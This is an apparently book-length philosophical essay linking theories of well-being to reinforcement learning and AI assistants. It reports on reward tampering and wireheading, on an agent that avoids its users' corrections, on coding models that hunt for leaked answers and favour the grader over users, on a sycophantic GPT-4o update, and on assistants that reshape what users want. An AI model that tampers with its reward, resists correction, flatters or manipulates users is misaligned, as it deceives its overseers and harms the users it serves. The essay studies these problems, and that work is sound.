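Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same answers. Benjamin and colleagues point out that economists often take people's choices to show what is good for them, while psychologists often identify a person's welfare with how she feels. When someone takes the higher salary though she expects to be less happy, the psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues say she mistakenly gives too little weight to her feelings. An economist who trusts choices would say she cares about something besides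 her feelings and has got more of it.

Better instruments would not settle whether a climb was good for the climber. Suppose a perfect meter recorded every pleasure and pain the climb brought her, from the first day of planning to the end of her life, and the total was well below zero. Suppose we also knew for certain that she understood this and would make the same choice again. A hedonist and a desire theorist could accept all of these facts and still disagree about the answer.

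## A learning agent that can alter its own reward

An engineer who builds a learning agent has to decide whether to train it to increase a signal it receives, which is in some ways like a pleasure, or to bring about a state of the world, which is more like the object of a desire. The choice matters most when the agent can interfere with the signal.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in steps. At each step it is in some state, such as a position in a maze, and takes an action that may lead to another state. It then receives a reward, which is a number and can be negative. By trial and error, the agent learns which actions bring the most reward in the long run, with later rewards usually counting for less. Training increases the discounted sum

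$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots,$$

where $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the successive rewards and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If the reward is the same number $r$ at every step for ever, the sum is $r/(1-\gamma)$.

### Can any goal be written as a reward?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, the idea that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out when the hypothesis is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

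Four of these come from the standard theory of rational choice. Given any two options, a person must either prefer one or rank them equally. Her preferences must not form a cycle. If she prefers an apple to a banana, she must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate. And if she ranks the banana between the other two, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate must be exactly as good to her as the banana.

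The remaining condition is about time. If the same step $t$ comes before either of two futures, the difference in value between them may shrink, but only by a factor $\gamma(t)$ that depends on the step. The value $u$ of taking step $t$ and then having history $h$ is therefore

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Some views about well-being conflict with these conditions. Scanlon doubts that anyone could compare very different goods, which calls the first condition into question. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also warns that a reward function cannot express goals that involve incomparable values. Portmore's view that success redeems past sacrifices conflicts with the condition about time, because it implies that finishing is worth more after a painful decade than after an easy one. A reward for the latest step cannot reflect this difference unless the state includes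 a record of what the person has given up.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) also proves that some tasks have no such reward function. For example, one might want a robot to turn left in one of two rooms and right in the other, without caring which is which. No reward for single turns can express this, because whether a left turn is good depends on what the robot does in the other room. Adding memory to the state solves this problem too.

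Bowling and colleagues also distinguish between goals about what the agent observes and goals about what its designer observes. If the designer wants something that the agent cannot see, someone else has to supply the reward. Their theorem shows that a suitable reward function exists, but it does not guarantee that the device delivering the reward will keep computing that function once the agent has had access to the device.

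### A robot and its dirt sensor

Suppose a robot's job is to keep a room clean, and its reward comes from a dirt sensor. In a clean room the sensor gives a reward of 0.8, because it always picks up a few specks that nobody minds. The robot can also alter the sensor so that it gives a reward of 1 whatever the room is like. With a discount factor of 0.9, cleaning is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8, and altering the sensor is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A robot that maximises reward will alter the sensor and leave the room dirty.

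The engineer could instead have the robot predict how each plan would affect the room. The robot would score the plans with a utility function that gives 1 for each step when the room is clean and 0 for each step when it is dirty, so it would clean the room.

| What the robot adds up | Cleaning | Altering the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from the sensor | 8 | 10 |
| Utility of the room | 10 | 0 |

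The reward-maximising robot's choice also depends on how much it discounts later reward. If altering the sensor takes three steps without reward, a discount factor of 0.9 reduces its value to 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, and the robot does better to clean. With a discount factor of 0.99, altering the sensor would remain the better choice for up to 22 such steps. A robot that learns only by trial and error must also happen to alter the sensor at least once before it can learn that doing so brings more reward, but one that can predict the effects of its actions might work this out in advance.

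*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this kind of case by separating the reward a state should produce from the reward the agent observes. A "self-delusion function" converts the first into the second, and if the sensor has been altered, it returns 1 for every input. The word "wireheading" comes from experiments with electrodes in the brain, including some in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate themselves.

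### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, stated the problem in general terms. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent change its own inputs in any way, and asked which agents would use it. Their agents were close relatives of AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run. In Bill Hibbard's summary in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), a reward-seeking agent can get the maximum reward of 1 at every step with the box and averages less than 1 without it, so it will use the box. Hibbard adds that their arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs.

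Ring and Orseau argued that an agent with a goal would use the box too, because the goal they gave it was a pattern in its observations, and the box can produce any pattern. Giving an agent a goal rather than a reward makes no difference if the goal is about what the agent will observe. An agent that tries to predict its inputs would also use the box, since inputs it controls are easy to predict. Only the agent that seeks knowledge would not consistently use it, because it learns little from observations it has made up.

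### Remedies and their assumptions

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses two ways an agent can tamper with its reward: changing the program that computes it, or feeding that program false information, as the cleaning robot does.

They illustrate the first with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but the program rewards rocks by mistake. The agent can visit a user who will correct the program, or it can step on tiles that change the program directly. An ordinary reward-maximiser sets the program to reward both and collects both.

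One remedy is for the agent to judge every future by its current reward program. It gains nothing by switching to a more generous program, since it would judge the results by the old one. However, if it foresees that a corrected program would change its later behaviour, it will avoid the user and go on collecting rocks. In the translator's place, such an agent would also refuse the pill that removes her wish for a real translation, because the life that follows is worse by her present wishes. To get the diamonds, the designers have to make the agent plan as if its reward program would never change, so that it neither seeks nor avoids correction.

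Another remedy is to make the agent treat the reward program as evidence of what its users want. An agent that trusts the user's correction will go to the user as soon as possible to learn what to collect. But the designers must tell the agent in advance how to interpret the evidence, and if they get this wrong, it may ignore a genuine correction.

None of this helps the cleaning robot, whose reward program is unchanged but receives false information. To address this, Everitt and colleagues discuss Hibbard's proposal to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world. A robot that knows it has altered its sensor still believes the room is dirty, so it expects no reward for the change. This works only if the reward program can read the robot's beliefs correctly and some of the robot's observations reveal what the room is really like. The robot must also have no reason to tamper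 with the model that produces its beliefs.

This robot does not try to deceive itself, but if someone else deceived it, it would score as well as if the room were clean. Likewise, the translator scores well in the experience machine on the version of the desire theory that Heathwood first defended. An agent that plans by its present beliefs about what would really happen will avoid the box, even if its reward would be just as high inside.

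### Models that pursue the score

AI companies now train language models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, rewarding a model when its code passes a set of tests. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave such models unfamiliar problems in an environment where the answers were not available. Nearly every model tried to find an existing answer instead of working one out, and most of these attempts came on the hardest problems. The models were looking for an easier way to pass, not changing how passes were awarded, so this is not quite reward tampering.

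It also does not show that the models were trying to get reward. Gui attributes the behavior to a shortcut they had learned in training environments where the answer did leak. A model might search for answers out of something like habit, as a person might still check a drawer where she used to keep her keys.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to tell whether a model is seeking reward or acting only from habit. The researchers trained copies of a model on invented documents that gave them opposite beliefs about what the grader prefers, then compared their behavior. If a model acts only from habit, its beliefs about the grader should have little effect on what it does. They applied the method to gpt-oss-120b and to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training. On their tests, models without safety training tended to follow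 the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. On some coding and alignment tasks, this tendency grew over o3's training.

In one example, a user asks for an odd number, but other text in the prompt reveals that the grader rewards even numbers. The researchers say they chose such transcripts because they were striking, so the comparison between copies is better evidence. It suggests that some models come to aim at something like reward and that the amount of training matters, so one cannot assume that every agent trained with rewards aims at them.

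### Reward and pleasure, utility and desire

An agent that cares only about its reward signal would use the delusion box because it has no reason to prefer a signal caused by a clean room to one produced by the box. Reward matters to this agent as pleasure does to a hedonist, who counts a pleasure the same whether or not its object is real.

But a reward need not feel like anything, and there is a mathematical reason to doubt that it corresponds to pleasure at all. Suppose we subtract 2 from every reward in the robot's task. Cleaning now earns −1.2 a step and altering the sensor earns −1, so the totals are −12 and −10, and the robot still does best to alter the sensor. If reward were pleasure, we would have made a pleasant existence unpleasant without changing what the robot should do. Multiplying every reward by a thousand would not change what it should do either, although Bentham would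 say that a pleasure a thousand times as intense is worth a thousand times as much.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues more broadly that language models cannot feel or suffer because they do not have to keep themselves alive. On this view, a bitter taste is bad for an animal because it signals the danger of poison, while a low score signals no such danger to a language model. Someone who thinks that feeling depends on how a mind processes information, whatever the mind is made of, will not accept this argument, but would still need more evidence that a model feels than the fact that it receives a number.

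A trained agent also doesn't have to aim at reward. Reward changes an agent during training, and engineers can switch it off afterwards without stopping the agent from acting. An agent that has learned to clean may keep cleaning. Hedonists hold that pleasure is good for people whether or not they aim at it, but nothing in reinforcement learning implies that reward is good for the agent.

Utility over states is like desire in the plain desire theory, because a clean room counts whether or not the robot gets any signal that it is clean. The robot has to act on its estimate of the room's state, but people also have to act on their beliefs about whether they are getting what they want. The comparison fails if wanting something requires finding it appealing, since the robot need not find a clean room appealing, just as Heathwood's joyless chess player does not find winning appealing. At most,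 the robot has a behavioural desire, and its utility function may only describe what its engineer wants.

Bowling and colleagues' theorem makes the contrast between reward and utility less sharp. If the translator's preferences meet the theorem's conditions, some reward function ranks ten years of translating above ten years of cards, even though she would have enjoyed the cards more. This reward function represents her preferences and does not measure her enjoyment.

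### Agents that set their own goals

The usual designs have no way to represent an aim that an agent reaches without reward. This might seem to be because engineers choose the goals, but it is also true of agents that choose their own. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, survey work on such agents, which they call autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". They define a goal as a pair

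$$g = (z_g, R_g),$$

where $z_g$ is a compact description of the goal and $R_g$ is a function that measures progress towards it. The same function supplies the reward.

A robot arm's goal might be to move a block to a particular position. It could earn a reward of 1 when the block is close enough and 0 otherwise. In each round, the agent picks a goal, tries to reach it, computes its own reward and updates its behaviour. Many of these agents also learn from failures by changing the goal afterwards. If the arm aimed for the left corner but pushed the block into the right one, it can treat the right corner as the goal and reward itself for reaching it. Keller would not call this achieving a goal, since the arm was trying to do something else.

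If reward stands for enjoyment, such an agent cannot be like the translator and reach a goal without enjoyment, because the number $R_g$ gives to indicate success is also the reward. Heathwood's first reply similarly connected wanting something, believing one has it and being pleased. He had to argue for that connection, but the engineers build it into the definition of a goal, so their agents are no evidence that he was right about people.

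An agent can also pick a goal without adopting it on reflection. Simple autotelic agents select from goals that someone else has described, and even advanced ones usually choose goals in order to explore or improve their skills. The definition doesn't require an agent to consider whether a goal is worth reaching or to keep endorsing it afterwards.

### Rewarded for beating a standard

In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) separated success from the signal that an agent learns from. Their simulated agents lived in a grid with walls, where food was worth +1 and poison −1. This "objective" reward $r$ measured how well an agent did. The agent itself learned from a "subjective" reward,

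$$f = w_1 r + w_2 (r - Q) + w_3 (r - \rho),$$

where $Q$ is the value the agent already expects from the action, $\rho$ is a fixed aspiration level, and the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ determine how much each part counts. The researchers searched through more than a thousand combinations of weights, and through different aspiration levels, for those that led to the most objective reward. The table shows the average total for the best agent of each kind, with "low" where they give no figure.

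| World | Objective reward only | Expectations only | Comparison only | Expectations and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, food stays put | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Small, agent moved away after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Small, food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Large, agent moved away after eating | Low | Low | 103 | 130 |

Comparison helps because, with an aspiration level of 0.9, an empty square counts as a disappointment, and the agent soon prefers squares it has not tried. Expectations help when the food moves, because the agent stops valuing the old place sooner. In the large world, comparison alone can lead an agent to avoid the food, because the agent returns to the start after every meal and comes to value the start very negatively.

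If an agent's momentary happiness is its subjective reward, as Dubey and colleagues then assumed, the agents that do best are often unhappy. In the first world, the best comparing agent had a weight of 0.4 and lived for 2,500 steps, so its lifetime happiness was 0.4 × (2,097 − 0.9 × 2,500), or about −61. The agent that learned only from objective reward found much less food, but with a weight of 0.3 its lifetime happiness was 0.3 × 1,322, or about +397. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 would be happy on any empty square and would probably never find the food.

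Agents also faced a choice between ten options with uncertain payoffs. When the payoffs kept changing, the most successful agent's aspiration level rose at every step, and the agent grew steadily less happy as it succeeded. When all the options were nearly equally good, agents that made comparisons were unhappy and did no better than the others.

These results do not show that success requires dissatisfaction. When the payoffs were fixed and clearly different, a standard method that gives extra credit to options it knows little about scored 4,876, against 4,796 for the best comparing agent. Comparison may be a useful way to make a simple learner explore, but it is not the only way. Dubey and colleagues also acknowledge that they blur the distinction between "liking" and "wanting".

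The dissatisfied agent resembles someone who gets a great deal and enjoys little of it. It is less like the translator, because it succeeds by the designer's measure but learns only from its subjective reward. If it could set its own aspiration level and aimed at subjective reward, it would do best to set the level as low as possible and be happy with an empty square. This is the cleaning robot's solution, and much the same as Plant's automaximisation. The translator could also have lowered her standards, but her aim was the translation.

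The robot that plans by the state of the room is more like the translator. Suppose its dirt sensor breaks and always reports 0, but it can still see through a camera that the room is clean. It goes on cleaning, with a utility of 10 and a reward of 0. If the reward stood for enjoyment, the robot would be pursuing an aim it did not enjoy. But an engineer could remove the reward from this design without changing the robot's behaviour, so there is little reason to call it enjoyment. The translator, by contrast, took her lack of enjoyment into account when she decided to go on.

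## An assistant trained on its users' approval

The engineer with the cleaning robot only had to decide what counts as a clean room. A company that trains an AI assistant has to choose a reward too, but any reward will favour some view of what is good for the assistant's users. Different views of what is good for a user can conflict when he has chosen an aim he does not enjoy pursuing.

### An answer or a hint

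A man is learning Portuguese with an AI assistant. After some thought, he has told it to make him work answers out for himself. He dislikes the effort and does not expect to start liking it, though Locke thought practice could make disagreeable things pleasant. He still stands by the aim. One evening he asks how to say "I would have gone if you had told me". Reply A gives him the Portuguese sentence. Reply B reminds him that the "if" clause needs the subjunctive and asks him to try.

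A common way to train assistants is to show people two replies and ask which they prefer. As Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, explain, developers then train a second model to predict such preferences and use its scores as the reward. In the usual formula, if the two replies have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that someone prefers A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

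Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If people prefer the answer to the hint 70% of the time, the answer's score is higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Training makes higher-scoring replies more likely, so it favours the answer. An assistant trained only to get the highest score would give the answer every time, even though people preferred the hint in 30% of comparisons.

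The score depends on how often people chose a reply, not on how much the choice mattered to them. If seven people in ten slightly prefer the answer and the other three badly want the hint, the answer still scores 0.85 higher. The score also depends on what question people think they are answering. Someone who had read the man's instructions and judged the replies from a tutor's point of view would probably choose the hint, but someone who just clicks on the reply he likes better at the end of a long day may not.

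The company could instead score the replies by the man's stated aim, which favours the hint. It could also use a list of goods that includes competence, and this favours the hint too. But suppose he has no wish to learn Portuguese and only wants to get through a week's trip to Lisbon:

| What the reward measures | He wants to learn | He wants to get through the trip |
|---|---|---|
| What people choose at the time | Answer | Answer |
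| His stated aim | Hint | Answer |
| A list that includes competence | Hint | Hint |

If nothing else on the list outweighs competence, the assistant will make the traveller practise the subjunctive when he is trying to buy a train ticket. An objective-list theorist can reply that the theory gives nobody permission to interfere, but that reply isn't open to a company that trains its assistant to promote the list whatever users ask for. Hooker's list also includes autonomy, so the company could give autonomy enough weight that the assistant would just give him the answer, but it would then be choosing that weight for all its users.

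A hedonist would add up the learner's pleasures over his lifetime. On this view, the hint is better for him only if speaking Portuguese eventually brings him enough enjoyment to make up for the effort. If it never does, the hedonist has to recommend the answer, just as he recommended cards to the translator.

### What people approve of

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in a trial before the release seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers found its behaviour slightly off, but the company relied on the users' reactions and released it. OpenAI began to withdraw the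 update three days after completing the release, and later said the release had been the wrong decision.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that users' ratings had probably made the problem worse. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the ratings may not have been the only cause. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's forum, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

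Social media companies have faced a similar problem for longer, because they often rank posts by how likely people are to share, reply to or linger over them. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether 806 Twitter users wanted what such a ranking gave them (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). For each user, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown first and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked each user, for every tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

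Users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose the tweets, so time spent was a poor guide to whether people wanted the political ones. The algorithm's tweets also made people angrier by 0.27 standard deviations and happier by 0.12, so it is not obvious how a hedonist should judge them.

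Asking people what they want has drawbacks too. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty tweets for each user by what the user said they wanted. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents was about as common as before. This may partly reflect the small pool of tweets, about half of which the algorithm had picked. But judging a single tweet is also different from having an aim, since someone may want to understand his opponents and still say no to each of their tweets, just as the learner may want to speak Portuguese and still prefer to be given the answer every evening.

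Sharma and colleagues compared ratings with signs of later regret. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where some of them work. They looked for conversations that could give a user false beliefs, replace his value judgements with the assistant's, or lead him to act against his own values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

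The researchers also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then telling Claude "it wasn't me". But the share was above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

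These results are weaker evidence about regret than they may seem. Regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify people who had acted against their values, so these people's low ratings are unsurprising. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation and would have missed anyone who regretted a message a week later. When they tested a preference model on 360 invented prompts, choosing replies by its scores did not much change the share of harmful replies. Training on preferences therefore need not reproduce everything users reward with a thumbs-up.

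There is better evidence that help can leave people less able to manage alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the largest, about half the participants could use GPT-5 for eleven fraction problems, and then everyone attempted three more without it. The GPT-5 group solved 71% of the last three, compared with 77% for the others. In a similar experiment on reading comprehension, the GPT-5 group answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% for the others.

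In the fractions experiment, 61% of the participants with access to GPT-5 said they had mainly used it to get answers, and 27% said they had used it for hints or clarification. The first group solved 65% of the final problems and the second solved 76%. This looks like the difference between replies A and B, but participants chose how to use GPT-5, so those who asked for hints may have been keener. The two groups had done about equally well on easy problems beforehand, which counts somewhat against this explanation. A study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), has the same limitation. People who had asked for AI help later got 3.42 items right per minute without it, and people who had not asked got 3.86.

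Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the assistant away, so the effect may not last. Their participants also had little reason to want to be good at fractions, because their pay did not depend on their answers. In this respect they are more like the traveller than the learner. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who has GPS can forget how to navigate by the stars without becoming any less able to live by his values. On their view, whether a lost skill matters depends on what the person cares about, but on a list theory that includes competence, the loss is bad for him whatever he cares about.

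### Assistants that change what people want

So far the learner has kept his aim, but an assistant could also get better ratings by talking him out of it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start. Similarly, the learner's assistant might persuade him that nobody needs to learn languages any more, which would do to his judgement what the cleaning robot did to its sensor.

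Carroll and colleagues represent this by letting the reward depend on the person's state of mind, $\theta$, which includes his preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's actions can change $\theta$. If each step counts for as much as the person values it at the time, the total over $H$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what the assistant does. Suppose a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates this and values it at −100. But it turns him into a believer, and from then on he values each further conspiracy theory at +100. After three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, and it keeps growing, so the system does best to convert him.

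A system that instead goes by what the person wanted at the start will try to keep Bob believing in conspiracy theories if he already believes in them when it first learns what he wants. It would also treat Derek badly. Derek, whom Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He has done nothing about it, but his assistant could motivate him. Once he is a poet, he will hate being one. The assistant, going by his original wish, will still make him a poet and keep encouraging him, although he would by then value each step at −10.

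Like the translator, Derek chooses an aim that will not make him happy. But he turns against his aim once he has reached it, while she would choose hers again. An assistant that helped her would therefore not have to choose between her earlier and later wishes.

Alice, Bob and Derek are invented, but some evidence suggests that ordinary conversations with an assistant change what people want. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that after people talked to an AI about personal matters every day for a month, their stated preference for turning to humans fell by 10.3% and their preference for AI rose by 11.6%. They were not using a companion app, and nobody had instructed the AI to provide emotional support. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), sharing feelings with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human next time. This happened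 even to people who had not chosen the AI, although its support was better only for those who had chosen it. If these findings are right, coming to prefer AI is not good evidence that it has helped.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an assistant whose user may change:

| What the assistant goes by | Main problem |
|---|---|
| What the user wants at each moment | It pays to make him easier to please |
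| What he wants at the end | His earlier objections count for nothing |
| What he wanted at the start | It may hold him to aims he has good reason to drop |
| What he would have wanted at each point without the assistant | It cannot help him find better aims |
| What he wants at each moment, as long as his wants develop as they would have without the assistant | It may have to do almost nothing |
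| What he wants now, ignoring the future | Clickbait can still pay, and the assistant is less capable |
| One set of wants that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to decide which set that is |
| Only what is at least as good as no assistant, by every set of wants he might come to have | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

They conclude that each of these objectives either leads to influence that people would not want or makes the assistant too cautious. The last objective is the safest, but it would probably prevent the assistant from teaching Portuguese to anyone who might come to resent the lessons.

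### Satisfying old desires or creating new ones

If the assistant talks the learner out of his aim and he becomes content with quick answers, has it benefited him? The political philosopher Brian Barry suggested in 1989 that a desire theorist could say, "We are in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires." Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, calls this the reactive view. On the opposing, proactive view, a person benefits whenever he acquires a new desire and it is satisfied. The plain desire theory is proactive, because it counts every new satisfied desire toward a person's total well-being.

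The proactive view is plausible when someone introduces a friend to a hobby that the friend comes to love. It also helps explain why death is bad for a newborn, who has no plans for death to frustrate. Most people would agree that giving someone a desire he cannot satisfy harms him, so it would be odd if giving him one he can satisfy never helped him.

The reactive view is more plausible for Parfit's addict, and for an example from the German philosopher Christoph Fehige. Suppose we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. It is hard to believe that we have done her a favour. The American philosopher Connie Rosati explains such cases by saying that what is good for a person must suit her, but someone given new desires through hypnosis has been changed to suit what she gets. This seems to be what happened to Alice.

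Dietz argues that the reactive view is nevertheless hard to state. If a hypnotist makes a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*, it seems that she would be better off with the book, even if the hypnosis itself did her no good. Likewise, once the learner wants only quick answers, giving him quick answers seems to benefit him. A company that looks only at his current satisfaction will find nothing wrong.

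One solution Dietz considers is to leave out a desire only when judging the choice that would create it. The company could not then count the learner's new contentment as a reason to talk him out of his aim, but once he had changed, it could count getting the answers he wants as good for him. This seems the right rule for a company that might profit from changing its users. But it is a strange account of well-being, because how well the man's life is going would depend on who is asking and when. It would also stop a teacher from counting a pupil's new love of Portuguese poetry as a benefit of her lessons.

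Even the reactive view does not imply that the learner lost anything when he gave up his aim. A desire theorist can call it a loss only by counting a desire that the learner no longer has, as with the pill that removes the translator's wish. An objective-list theorist can more easily say that the learner is worse off, because he will never speak Portuguese.

### What should the assistant aim at?

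Companies that train an assistant to satisfy its users' preferences still have to choose between the preferences users show in their ratings, those they state, and those they may have later, even though this approach seems to avoid deciding what is good for users. If the assistant can also influence those preferences, satisfying them doesn't prove that it has served users well.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that an assistant should instead meet the standards of its role, which for a general-purpose assistant are those of an ideal assistant. It argues that training on comparisons often works this way already, because the people who compare replies for developers usually apply standards such as harmlessness rather than their own preferences as users. The argument fits someone who judges replies as a tutor would, but not the thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update, which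 came from users.

The proposal handles the Portuguese example well. A good tutor gives the learner a hint, and a good interpreter gives the traveller the sentence. But general-purpose assistants lack the long-established standards that tutors and interpreters have. Before the assistant can apply either set of standards, it has to know which role the man wants it to play, which again raises the question of his aim. A company that writes new standards for general-purpose assistants could write them to suit itself.

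Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, argue that developers should design AI systems that help people flourish as well as prevent harm. They take flourishing to include health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships, and accept that the mixture will differ between people and cultures. Because they recognize the danger of paternalism, they think people and communities should decide what a system pursues, and that anyone who wants a system that simply follows instructions should be able to have one. They contrast guidance that a user has consented to with goals that someone else imposes.

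The learner has plainly consented to hints, and the traveller has not. But if consent always decides, an assistant following this proposal would act much like one that follows users' stated aims. The two would differ mainly when users have not said what they want, as many people who ask a quick question have not. The assistant must then rely on a default its developers chose. Paternalism is hardest to avoid in these cases, because users may not know that anyone has made a choice for them. Drawing on several accounts of flourishing reduces the risk of imposing a single mistaken one, but it does not settle what the assistant should do when the accounts conflict, as they do about the translator.

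Developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and some use them to generate training data. OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the GPT-4o update was released, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured it. OpenAI has since said that it gives significant weight to people's welfare and will block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when users' ratings look good. These commitments would help to prevent flattery, but they don't settle whether an assistant should give the man a hint or an answer, since neither flatters him.

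Following the user's stated aim seems the best policy for someone like the learner, who has thought about what he wants. But it is harder for the assistant to know what to do when he says one evening, "Just tell me." He may be like Locke's drunkard at his usual drinking hour, or he may have changed his mind. If he has changed his mind, refusing him is paternalistic, but if he hasn't, giving in defeats the purpose of his instruction. The assistant could ask him, though he may be too tired to judge well. He could also agree in advance that he can change the rule only in the morning. That would protect his aim from a passing mood, but he would have to wait overnight for a sentence he might need at once.
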